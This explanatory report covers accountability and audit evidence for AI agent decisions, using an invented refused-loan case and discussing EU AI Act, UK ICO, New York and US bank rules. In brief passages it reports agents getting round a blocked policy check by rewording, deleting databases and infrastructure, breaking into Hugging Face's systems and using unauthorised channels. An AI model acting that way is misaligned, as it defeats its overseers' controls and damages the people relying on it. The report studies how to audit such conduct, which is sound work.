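# Accountability for decisions made by AI agents: who should be able to audit them, and on what questions

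## What an AI agent's decision is and what it means to answer for one

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, such as databases, browsers, payment services or other agents. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers, make purchases and screen applications, often with no person approving each step. When one of those steps causes somebody to lose money or access to a service, that person, a regulator, a court or the business itself may want an explanation. Accountability for agent decisions is about who can demand the explanation, who has to give it, and what records are needed to make it useful.

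The word "agent" has no settled legal meaning. The European Commission's guidance page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* treats an agent as something that takes in information from its environment and acts on it. The Act, the European Union's general AI law, has no separate category for agents, but its rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition. It includes only products that work with little supervision, break a broad goal into at least three tool uses of their own choosing, change things outside themselves, and adapt to new kinds of task. A lender's loan-handling agent would probably fail the last test because it does one job, but its refusals still need explaining. The looser definition in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an AI system with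 tools that let it act, therefore suits questions of accountability better.

### How an agent works

A typical agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot query a database or send money itself. A second program, called the scaffold or orchestration layer, does that. The scaffold sends the model the goal, the instructions, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run one tool with particular inputs. The scaffold checks a tool call against the applicable permissions, may ask a person to approve it, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the updated text back to the model. The loop continues until the model returns a final answer or the scaffold stops it.

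It is hard to measure how often a person steps into that loop. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined 998,481 tool calls made by its customers' software and estimated that 73% had some human involvement and 0.8% were irreversible. Claude did the classifying and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%). New users of the company's coding agent let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. These figures date from late 2025 and early 2026, cover only one company's models, and are weighted heavily towards software engineering. Actions outside the 0.8% can also do lasting harm, since an applicant may lose a flat before a lender reverses a wrongful refusal.

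The scaffold can write a log entry at each turn of the loop. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful entry as one that records the tool's name, its full inputs, its output, the time and the result of any policy check. Many logs record less. In one of the paper's examples, a log shows that an agent called a database but omits both the query and the data that came back, so an auditor can't tell what the agent requested or received. Some customers may get no log at all. Staufer and colleagues found from public documentation that 10 of 30 widely used agents gave detailed traces of their actions, while 12 offered no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user hit a usage limit.

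### A refused loan

In this invented case, a person applies to an online lender for 8,000 euros. The lender's agent takes the application, queries a credit bureau, and sends the applicant's payslips to a fraud-checking agent that another company runs. The second agent returns a fraud flag, although the payslips are genuine. The lender's agent refuses the loan 40 seconds after receiving the application, and no human reviews the refusal.

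The lender's log is decent by ordinary standards. It is digitally signed, so anyone checking it later can detect a change. It records who acted, what they did, which data the agent accessed, and the time and state of each step. It does not record the version of the lending policy in force at the time, the grant of authority that allowed the agent to refuse anyone, or the grounds for the fraud flag.

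The AI Act has terms for most of the parties. *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The lender is therefore the deployer of its agent, and if it built the agent it is also the provider. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also distinguishes the provider of the agent from the provider of the model inside it, which may be a separate legal entity with different obligations. The applicant is an affected person, a term the Act uses in its definition of AI literacy but Article 3 does not define. Here it means anyone whose interests are affected by an agent's decision, whether or not they used the agent.

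### What it means to answer for a decision

People use "accountability" for almost anything good about an institution, from openness to fairness. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens needed a narrower definition so that he could check whether European public bodies were accountable. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

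Under this definition, publishing information is not accountability, because no particular forum has to examine it. Consulting people beforehand doesn't count either, because the actor accounts for conduct after the fact, and neither does an explanation that the actor is free to withhold. Bovens takes a middle position in an old dispute about consequences. They have to be possible, but nobody has to impose them, and someone other than the forum can hold the power to do so. Many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone, but they get results because a parliament or a minister can act on what they find.

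For the loan, the actor is the lender. It cannot be the agent, because Bovens's actors are people and organisations, which can owe an explanation and face consequences for a bad one. Software can do neither in the sense he needs. An agent may produce text that looks like a justification, and the lender may pass it on, but the lender still owes the explanation. The forum might be a financial supervisor, a court, or an ombudsman to whom the applicant complains. Bovens points out that different forums ask for different information and judge by different criteria, so a lender that has satisfied one has not necessarily satisfied another.

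His definition leaves open what the actor must be able to produce. Nian and colleagues fill that gap by distinguishing accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and, if it did not, who was responsible. A system has auditability when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that purpose. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. An auditor can start work months after the refusal, but the lender must have built in auditability beforehand, because nobody can later recover a fact that has changed if no one recorded it.

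Their notion of accountability includes less than Bovens's. It has an auditor and a verdict, but nobody is obliged to appear and no consequences follow. The two notions are reasonably compatible if "accountability" keeps Bovens's meaning and "auditability" refers to what the actor needs in order to give an honest account.

Nian and colleagues also claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. That goes too far if it means full records are always required. Some laws impose strict liability, under which a company must compensate for harm it caused even if it was not at fault. A forum applying such a law doesn't need to know which policy the agent followed. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) concedes that strict liability requires evidence of what was done and what resulted, but not of the mandate or the rationale. So a forum always needs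 some evidence, and how much depends on the question it is asking.

When the forum does ask about compliance, the log may lack the information needed to answer. Nian and colleagues show that if a rule depends on a fact that none of the relevant log entries has a place for, compliance can't be determined from the log, however many events it holds. Suppose the lender had changed its policy that month to require human review of every refusal based on a fraud flag. If the log didn't record which version of the policy was in force, nobody could tell from it whether this refusal broke the rule.

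### Documents about the system, records of the decision

If asked about the refusal, the lender might offer a model card, in which a developer sets out a model's intended use and test results. It might also offer security certificates such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, or a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses. All of this is system-level documentation, whereas decision-level evidence consists of records about one particular decision, such as the query sent to the credit bureau and the bureau's response.

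The market mostly supplies system-level documents. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 25 had some documented compliance standard, but only 4 had a system card (a developer's safety report) covering the agent itself and not just the underlying model.

Even an excellent test score cannot settle a dispute about one case. Suppose a fraud checker catches 90% of forged payslips and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. If 100 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, it flags 90 of those and 99 of the 9,900 honest ones, so slightly more than half of its flags are wrong. If all 99 honest applicants disputed their flags, the lender could truthfully quote the 1% figure to each of them and be wrong every time. To find out whether a particular flag is correct, someone has to examine the applicant's payslips and how the checker assessed them.

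The tested system may also differ from the one that acted, because tools and outside services change and deployers alter instructions and permissions. Anthropic concludes from its own data that tests before release cannot fully characterise how an agent behaves in use, because the model, the user and the product all shape how much the agent does on its own. System-level documents are still relevant to the dispute. If the fraud checker's documentation excluded scanned payslips, that would matter a great deal, but only once a record showed that these payslips were scans.

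Records of individual decisions can also leave questions unanswered. In *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, Solozobov (2026) uses "container fallacy" for the assumption that having a log means having the answer. He examines three incidents with coding agents: a deleted database at Replit in July 2025, a destructive command in the editor Cursor that August, and the destruction of the site DataTalks.Club's cloud infrastructure in February 2026. In each case the destructive action is documented, but no single record shows under what rules anyone had authorised it. He worked from public incident reports and a user's forum post, so the companies may hold records that would answer the question. In the lender's case, the log itself lacks this information.

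### Where agents strain older practice

In a loan system that runs on written rules, it is clear where a decision begins and ends. The system applies the rules to the data, and anyone with the same data and rules can reproduce the result. An agent's decision may have no clear beginning or end. The lender's agent issued the refusal, but the fraud flag had arguably decided the outcome several steps earlier, and an agent that had chosen a different check might never have received a flag. Failed steps can matter too. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to email a customer and is blocked by a policy check, then sends the email on a second attempt with changed wording and a person's approval. An auditor who sees only the final email cannot tell whether the agent complied from the start or got around the policy after being blocked.

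Solozobov rated four kinds of decision system on six types of evidence to gauge the difference. Rule-based systems produced five of the six by design, and systems in which agents delegate to other agents produced none. The ratings are one author's analysis of architectures, not measurements of working systems. It is plausible that delegating agents produce less evidence than rule-based systems, even if a rating of zero is too low, and a single agent with a fixed set of tools would do better.

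Several companies may have contributed to the result. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and large organisations had it long before software did. Forums often deal with it by holding the whole organisation to account and leaving it to work out internally who did what. That works less well when the contributors are different firms. The lender's management can order its own staff to explain themselves, but it can demand an explanation from the fraud-checking company only if a contract gives it that power. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, warns that a supervisor may see only the final output while another company controls the logs that matter. The model's provider may not be able to help either. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to tell which of the separate requests it receives from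 a customer belong to the same agent session.

An auditor can read the rule that led a rule-based system to refuse. A language model's output comes from a calculation over billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way, and the reasoning text some models write before acting may not reflect what produced the action. This makes it hard to establish what led the agent to refuse, but not why it was allowed to refuse, which depended on policies and permissions outside the model. Solozobov argues that a log should record these as structured facts, namely the agent's mandate and the limits it checked, and that this doesn't require a transcript of the model's reasoning. The lender could have stored the policy version and the grant of authority with ordinary software. The grounds for the fraud flag are harder to establish, because they depend on what the other company's agent did with the payslips,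 and that company may not have kept a record.

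## Who should be entitled to ask, and on what grounds

Whether anyone can make the fraud-checking company explain its flag depends partly on who is asking. A party has standing if it has a recognised claim to evidence about a decision. Laws grant standing to some parties but leave out others with good reasons to ask, so this section starts from the reasons. A party might claim evidence because it can impose consequences, bears the harm, must answer to others for the agent, or acts for the public. Each ground entitles a different set of people to ask about the refused loan.

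### Four grounds, tested on the loan

The power to impose consequences is the ground closest to Bovens's definition of a forum. It gives standing to the financial supervisor, the courts and a bank that could stop funding the lender. The applicant, who can only complain and try to borrow elsewhere, has no standing here. If this were the only ground, the bank could see the record of a refusal that did it no harm, while the applicant, who may lose a flat, could not. Bovens's example of the ombudsman is another reason not to rely on this ground alone.

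If the right to ask depends on being harmed, the applicant has the strongest claim. People who never dealt with the lender may also have one, such as a partner who was going to share the flat, though the landlord's letting agent's claim would be weak. The supervisor and any auditor have no standing on this ground, because the refusal did not harm them. A harmed person also has a claim only to evidence about their own case, so each of the 99 wrongly flagged applicants in the earlier example could prove one mistake but not find out how common such mistakes were. Some harmed people will never ask. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems to a city hotline.

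The lender has to answer to the applicant and the supervisor for what its agent did, so it can reasonably demand the reasons for the fraud flag from the company that raised it. A broker that recommended the lender and now has an angry customer can demand them on the same basis. The applicant cannot use this basis, because the applicant does not have to answer to anyone for the refusal. It also gives the right to ask to a party with a motive to keep the answer quiet, so a lender that obtains the reasons in order to account for the refusal should have to pass on whatever that account requires.

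The supervisor can also ask on the ground that it acts for the public, and so can independent auditors, researchers and journalists. This ground lets someone who has suffered no harm and holds no power ask about a pattern across many applicants. The applicant's private interest does not qualify on this ground. Anyone can claim to act for the public, including a competitor who wants to see the lender's rules, so someone has to decide which claims are genuine. Raji and colleagues object that lawmakers tend to define this group too narrowly, for example by reserving outside access under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, for academic researchers.

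A rule that recognized only one of these grounds would not work. A sensible rule would accept any of them and limit the questions to those that ground justifies. The applicant could ask about their own refusal, the broker about what it needs to tell its customer, and a researcher about a pattern without learning anyone's name.

### The parties often left out

Regulators, courts, affected people and deployers have the clearest grounds to ask about an AI agent's decisions, and existing law gives each of them some power to do so. Insurers and investors are easier to overlook, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count them among those who need a reliable way to check whether an AI company's promised safeguards exist. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, argue that providers and deployers cannot detect every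 incident themselves, and that some harms come to light only when affected people report them. They cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Some of those people may have been the services' own engineers, so the share reported by outsiders could be much lower.

The table applies these claims to the refused loan.

| Party | Main ground | A typical question |
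|---|---|---|
| Third party who never used the agent, such as the employer that issued the payslips | Bears the harm | Did the agent record our genuine payslips as forged, and whom did it tell? |
| Business partner, such as the broker | Must answer to others | Did the agent refuse our customer under the lending criteria you gave us? |
| Insurer | Can impose consequences | Was the agent acting within the limits you described when you bought the cover? |
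| Independent auditor | Acts for the public | Did this refusal comply with the policy in force that day? |
| Researcher | Acts for the public | Does this refusal fit a pattern of false flags on scanned payslips? |
| Journalist | Acts for the public | Who decided that the agent could refuse people without human review? |

Some parties have more than one ground for asking. An insurer has one because it can refuse to pay a claim, and it may have another because it has to justify its payments to its reinsurer. An auditor's ground depends on who sent it. If a lender hired the auditor to prepare for an inspection, the auditor is working for the lender, even if it cites the public interest in its report.

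### The dispute over outside auditors

An auditor outside the lender may be a firm it hires or someone with no contract with it. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, call anyone under contract an internal auditor and reserve "external" for those with no contract, such as most journalists and academics. Almost everyone accepts that companies may hire auditors. People disagree about whether those without a contract should be able to demand evidence, and whether hired auditors can substitute for them.

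The case for giving many people the right to ask rests largely on what outsiders have already found. Raji and colleagues give the example of the US standards agency NIST, which tested commercial face-recognition software for years without measuring how its accuracy differed between demographic groups. It began doing so only after an outside audit called Gender Shades. Some software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Raji and colleagues also argue that a company's own auditors tend to look for what worries its customers and regulators. When a police force buys a policing tool, for instance, the people it is used on are not customers and may have different complaints.

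Outside auditors have had to work without any right to evidence. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying how it delivered advertisements, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, and reviewed audits by journalists, regulators, law firms, consultancies and civil society groups. Only some audits led to results such as a product recall or a change of policy. Outside audits may simply achieve little, or they may fall short because auditors can publish findings but cannot make anyone respond. The review's evidence is consistent with both explanations.

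Those audits mostly examined datasets, models and products, while the main 2026 proposal covers whole companies. Brundage and colleagues want independent experts to verify the safety and security claims of companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, using confidential material and interviews with staff. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception. They recommend the lowest level for all such developers and the second level soon for the leading ones. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

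The lender might learn something useful about its model's provider from an audit of that kind, but the applicant wouldn't learn why the agent refused the loan. A proposal from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, comes closer to providing evidence about individual decisions. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious agent incidents, with access to full transcripts and the ability to rerun the models (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

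Cost is one of several reasonable objections to wide standing. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, which is disproportionate for a disputed loan of 8,000 euros. Cheaper checks are possible, but if every researcher and journalist could order one, the lender would pass the cost on to its borrowers.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason for refusing. Brundage and colleagues agree that many details should stay confidential, but they treat this as a reason to use auditors, who can examine secret material and publish only their conclusions, as financial auditors already do. Privacy is harder to deal with because the lender's records contain other people's payslips. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people in logged user data even when a company replaces names with codes. Security matters too, since publishing what triggers a fraud flag would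 help forgers avoid one. These are good reasons to limit what a researcher sees, but not to refuse the researcher any answer.

The remaining objection is that an audit can certify a system without revealing anything about it. *Can AI be Accountable?* repeats a warning from Birhane and colleagues about "audit-washing", in which a powerful organisation uses an audit to look accountable without being so. If most audits work this way, entitling more people to conduct them would add expense and false comfort. New York City has tested the idea.

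### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get a yearly independent bias audit of certain automated tools they use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

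For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city.

Most of the other employers may not have broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, and the employer decides whether any of these applies. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. When an employer publishes nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it is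 breaking the law or isn't covered. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. But Gerchick and colleagues (2025) also found few audits a year later, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

The published audits are poor evidence about hiring tools in general. Only 9 of their 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market do not meet that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report showing two ratios below 0.8, for reasons the researchers could not establish. A bad ratio could be used as evidence in a lawsuit against the employer, so withholding the report can be safer than publishing it.

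The city did little to find out more. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective", as the law firm DLA Piper recounts in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's hotline misrouted 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The news site Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received two complaints during the period, but this is very weak evidence that candidates were content, because the hotline may have misrouted other complaints.

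The law remains in force, and the department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes the department's plans to add 71 staff and create a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In October the department also proposed a rule that companies cannot escape liability under consumer-protection law by blaming their technology. Neither change is specific to hiring tools, so it is too early to say enforcement of Local Law 144 has improved.

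New York's experience supports the worry about empty audits, but it is a weak reason to reject outside scrutiny. The law gave the public a document but no way for anyone outside the city government to challenge an employer's claim that its tool was not covered. Even a perfect audit would have shown a rejected candidate only how the tool treated groups. For agents, standing must therefore include the right to ask whether an agent made or shaped the decision at all.

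### Auditors whom the company chooses and pays

*Auditing Work*, which draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that New York City's law never clearly defined an independent auditor, so auditors, software vendors and employers settled the definition among themselves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor who needs the employer's business next year has a reason to decide those questions in the employer's favour.

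Evidence from other industries suggests that this incentive matters. Raji and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the audited firm did. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient towards sites they had inspected before. Their review includes no comparable trial of AI audits, but there is no obvious reason why AI auditors would respond differently to the same incentives.

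The company can also influence an audit in ways other than through the fee. Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, helped frame the questions its auditors asked. Its competitor HireVue controlled the scope of its audit and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the report. In Bovens's terms, an auditor in this position is a weak forum, because the actor can choose it, narrow its questions and replace it if the judgement is unwelcome. Its work may still help the lender's managers find faults, but the applicant and the supervisor have much less reason to rely on it.

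To make an outside auditor independent, a regulator or an accreditation body should therefore choose it, and the money should come from a pooled fund or another source that the audited company does not control. The auditor should sell the company no other services. It also has to choose its own evidence. Otherwise, the lender could select 50 refusals with complete logs for it to examine. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors before publication, but not influence the conclusions. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and the industry.

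The benefit of rotating auditors regularly is less certain. Rotation limits familiarity between auditor and client, but a new auditor needs time to understand a complicated system, and Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether the trade-off is worthwhile. Both groups of researchers favour a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for company auditors after the energy firm Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Such a body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for careless or compliant work, which would give the auditor something to lose by pleasing the client.

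## What regulators ask and what they can demand

A regulator can obtain evidence without a contract or an invitation from the lender, which puts it in a stronger position than most auditors, but how much this helps depends on what the lender recorded. A regulator may want to know whether a firm's agents follow the rules across thousands of decisions or what happened in a single incident, and a log that is good enough for one purpose can be useless for the other.

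### A rate or a reconstruction

Suppose again that the lender's policy requires a person to review every refusal based on a fraud flag, and that the financial supervisor wants to know how often the lender breaks this rule. The supervisor needs a complete list of those refusals and a random sample from it. For each sampled refusal, it needs to know when the refusal happened, which policy was in force, and whether anyone reviewed it. If 12 of 300 sampled refusals broke the rule, the rate in the sample is 4%, and the rate among all such refusals is probably between 2% and 7%. If none of the 300 did, the supervisor can be fairly confident that the overall rate is below 1%.

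The supervisor must also be able to find the flagged cases. In the earlier example, the fraud checker flagged 189 of 10,000 applications, so a random sample of 300 would include only five or six flags. Without a searchable entry for flags, the supervisor would have to go through about 16,000 applications to find 300 of them.

Missing facts quickly make the rate less certain. If 30 of the 300 entries omit the policy version and the other 270 include 12 breaches, the rate in the sample could be anything from 4% to 14%. Gaps in logs are often not random, so the incomplete entries may contain a larger share of breaches than the rest. For instance, logging might fail mostly when the fraud-checking service is slow to respond, and the lender's agent may be most likely to go wrong in those cases.

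To reconstruct one incident, the supervisor needs every step in order, including any failed tool calls. For the refused loan, that means the payslips as the fraud checker received them, the checker's response, what the lender's agent did next, and the versions of the model, instructions and policy in use at the time. One gap may be enough to prevent an answer, because no other case can supply the missing step, whereas a sample is still usable with a few bad entries.

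Supervisors will often need to check whether a single incident is part of a wider pattern. If a reconstruction shows that the checker misread a scanned payslip, the supervisor can look for other refusals that involved scans, provided the lender recorded the file type.

### The AI Act's duties, step by step

Most of the AI Act's record-keeping duties apply only to high-risk systems. As the leasing federation Leaseurope notes, the Act lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which includes the lender's agent. A listed system is exempt if it does not materially influence decisions. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, an article by the developer of a logging tool, points out that it is hard to argue that an agent has no such influence when it calls tools and acts on the results. The exemption also excludes any system that profiles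 people, and a credit assessment nearly always involves profiling.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its life, so notes that staff write afterwards are not enough. The events must be relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. Under Article 13 the provider must also explain to deployers how to collect and interpret the logs.

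Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires. Six months is enough for a supervisor that samples recent decisions every quarter, but it is short for a dispute. An applicant who is refused a loan in January might complain to the lender, wait for a reply and go to an ombudsman in August. By then, a lender that keeps logs for only the minimum period may have deleted the relevant one. Privacy law also limits how long a lender can keep the logs.

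Under Article 21, if an authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must hand over the information and documents that demonstrate the system's conformity and give access to the logs under its control. The authority doesn't have to wait for an incident, so it can use this power to draw a sample. Article 21 binds only providers. Deployers have a more general duty under Article 26 to cooperate with the authorities, so a lender that bought its agent has a less specific obligation than one that built it.

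Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. The Act defines these as incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A mistaken loan refusal would rarely qualify. It might qualify if the checker flagged genuine payslips because of the applicant's ethnic origin, since that could be unlawful discrimination.

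The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but before informing the authorities it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction is important for agents because engineers naturally respond to an incident by rewriting the agent's instructions right away. Unless someone has saved the old version, nobody can then test whether it caused the failure.

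Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, the bodies that enforce the Act, full access to a provider's documentation and its training and testing data, as far as their tasks require. For a regulated lender, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. It can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has exhausted other checks or found them insufficient. The code could show whether the scaffold contained any check that would have stopped a refusal without human review. For a compliance question, that may be more useful than knowing why the model refused the loan, which the code would not explain.

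Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also request this evidence. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they send requests to the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. They also keep any existing power to ask companies directly. The same law puts the European Commission's AI Office in charge of supervising many agents whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisors. A lender that only uses such an agent stays under national supervision.

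Companies that breach the logging and retention duties can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security. For small and medium-sized firms, Article 99 sets the limit at the lower of the two. A company that gives an authority incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request faces a separate, smaller fine.

### When these duties start

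None of the duties in Articles 12, 13, 19, 21 and 26 applies to the lender yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Union said it delayed the duties because technical standards were late and national authorities had been appointed late. The Omnibus's recitals describe no change to what Annex III systems must log.

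Articles 73 and 74, which cover incident reporting and inspection powers, formally already apply. They are in a different chapter from the postponed provisions, and the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. But both articles concern high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies credit assessment as high-risk, has been postponed. The more natural reading is that the provider of a lender's credit assessment system has nothing to report under Article 73 until December 2027, though an authority could argue otherwise.

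Some agents may be exempt for longer. A provider that lawfully put a type of system on the market or into service before the rules apply can keep supplying that type without meeting them until its design changes significantly. Agents change often, so this exemption may not last long for most of them. It is less clear which changes would end it. Replacing the underlying model probably would. Rewording an instruction probably wouldn't, even though that can change who gets a loan.

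### Does the fraud checker fall outside the Act's logging duties?

Annex III covers AI systems intended to evaluate creditworthiness or set a credit score, but it excludes "AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The fraud-checking agent in the loan example only looks for forged payslips, so it is probably outside the high-risk category. The company that runs it would then have no duty under Articles 12, 19 and 21 to log its steps, keep the logs or give an authority access to them.

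Even if the fraud flag decided the outcome, the lender's agent remains high-risk because its purpose is to assess creditworthiness. Its log should include what it sent to the checker and what the checker returned. That would let the supervisor confirm that a flag caused the refusal, but not why the checker raised it.

There are two arguments that the checker is covered after all. First, if it returned a general score for the applicant's reliability and the lender used that score in its credit assessment, detecting fraud would no longer be its only purpose. Second, a supervisor could treat the two agents as parts of one credit-assessment system, though this argument is weaker when a separate company sells the checker to many customers as a standalone product. If neither argument succeeds, the system with the most influence on this refusal has the lightest record-keeping duties, and the supervisor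 has to rely on data protection law or on whatever the lender can obtain under its contract.

### The United Kingdom: data protection law

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, which covers an agent that handles personal information whether or not it is classed as high-risk. The ICO can serve an information notice, which obliges a firm to answer its questions, or an assessment notice, which lets it inspect how the firm handles data. It can already use these powers on a British lender whose agent handles personal information, whereas the AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027.

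In October 2026 the ICO confirmed it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute. Agents had reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and accessed outside systems, including Hugging Face's. The ICO's director of technology regulation said that an agent's autonomy is no excuse for poor compliance.

The ICO also opened a call for evidence about ordinary practice, which closed on 20 November. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) counts 30 requests for evidence, of which eight concern transparency and only three fairness and the reuse of data. In one request, the ICO asks about structured logs that record an agent's identity alongside its actions and reveal tampering. In another, it asks how logging helps firms comply when a decision has several stages.

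Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO already expects firms to be able to reconstruct what happened when an agent behaves unexpectedly. The ICO suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. It also wants firms to consider the whole workflow when they decide whether a person was meaningfully involved. A reviewer should have the authority to change the outcome and enough training to understand the system's limitations. By this standard, an employee who only checked that the applicant's payslips were legible would not count as having reviewed the refusal.

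These expectations are not binding (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). They will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law. They are still a firmer guide than the ICO's earlier report on agents, because the ICO told readers in the closing section, *Next steps*, not to treat that report as guidance.

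### Singapore: a voluntary framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's access to tools and data, decide in advance where a person must approve an action, test and monitor agents, and train the people who use them. The framework is voluntary and creates no new right to see an agent's logs. It may still help a supervisor, because a firm that has publicly adopted it will find it awkward to explain why nobody decided which actions needed human approval.

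Singapore has also gathered researchers and companies to agree on good practice. The resulting report on agents, which accompanies the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), lists ten principles, including auditability and a traceable identity for each agent. Some of the practices behind these principles are well established, but those for multi-agent systems and agents' supply chains are still being researched. The refused loan falls in this less developed area because it involved two companies' agents.

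### US bank supervisors: examination without fixed rules

US bank supervisors have broad powers to inspect a bank's records. The Bank Service Company Act extends these powers to some of the work that outside firms do for banks, which could include fraud checks. Supervisors therefore have more trouble deciding what a bank should have recorded than getting access to its records.

US bank regulators' main guidance on models does not cover AI agents. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued it in April with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers ordinary statistical credit scores, so it could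 apply to a bank's scoring model but not to the agent that consults it.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, even for the models it covers. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says banks' general risk-management duties still apply to agents.

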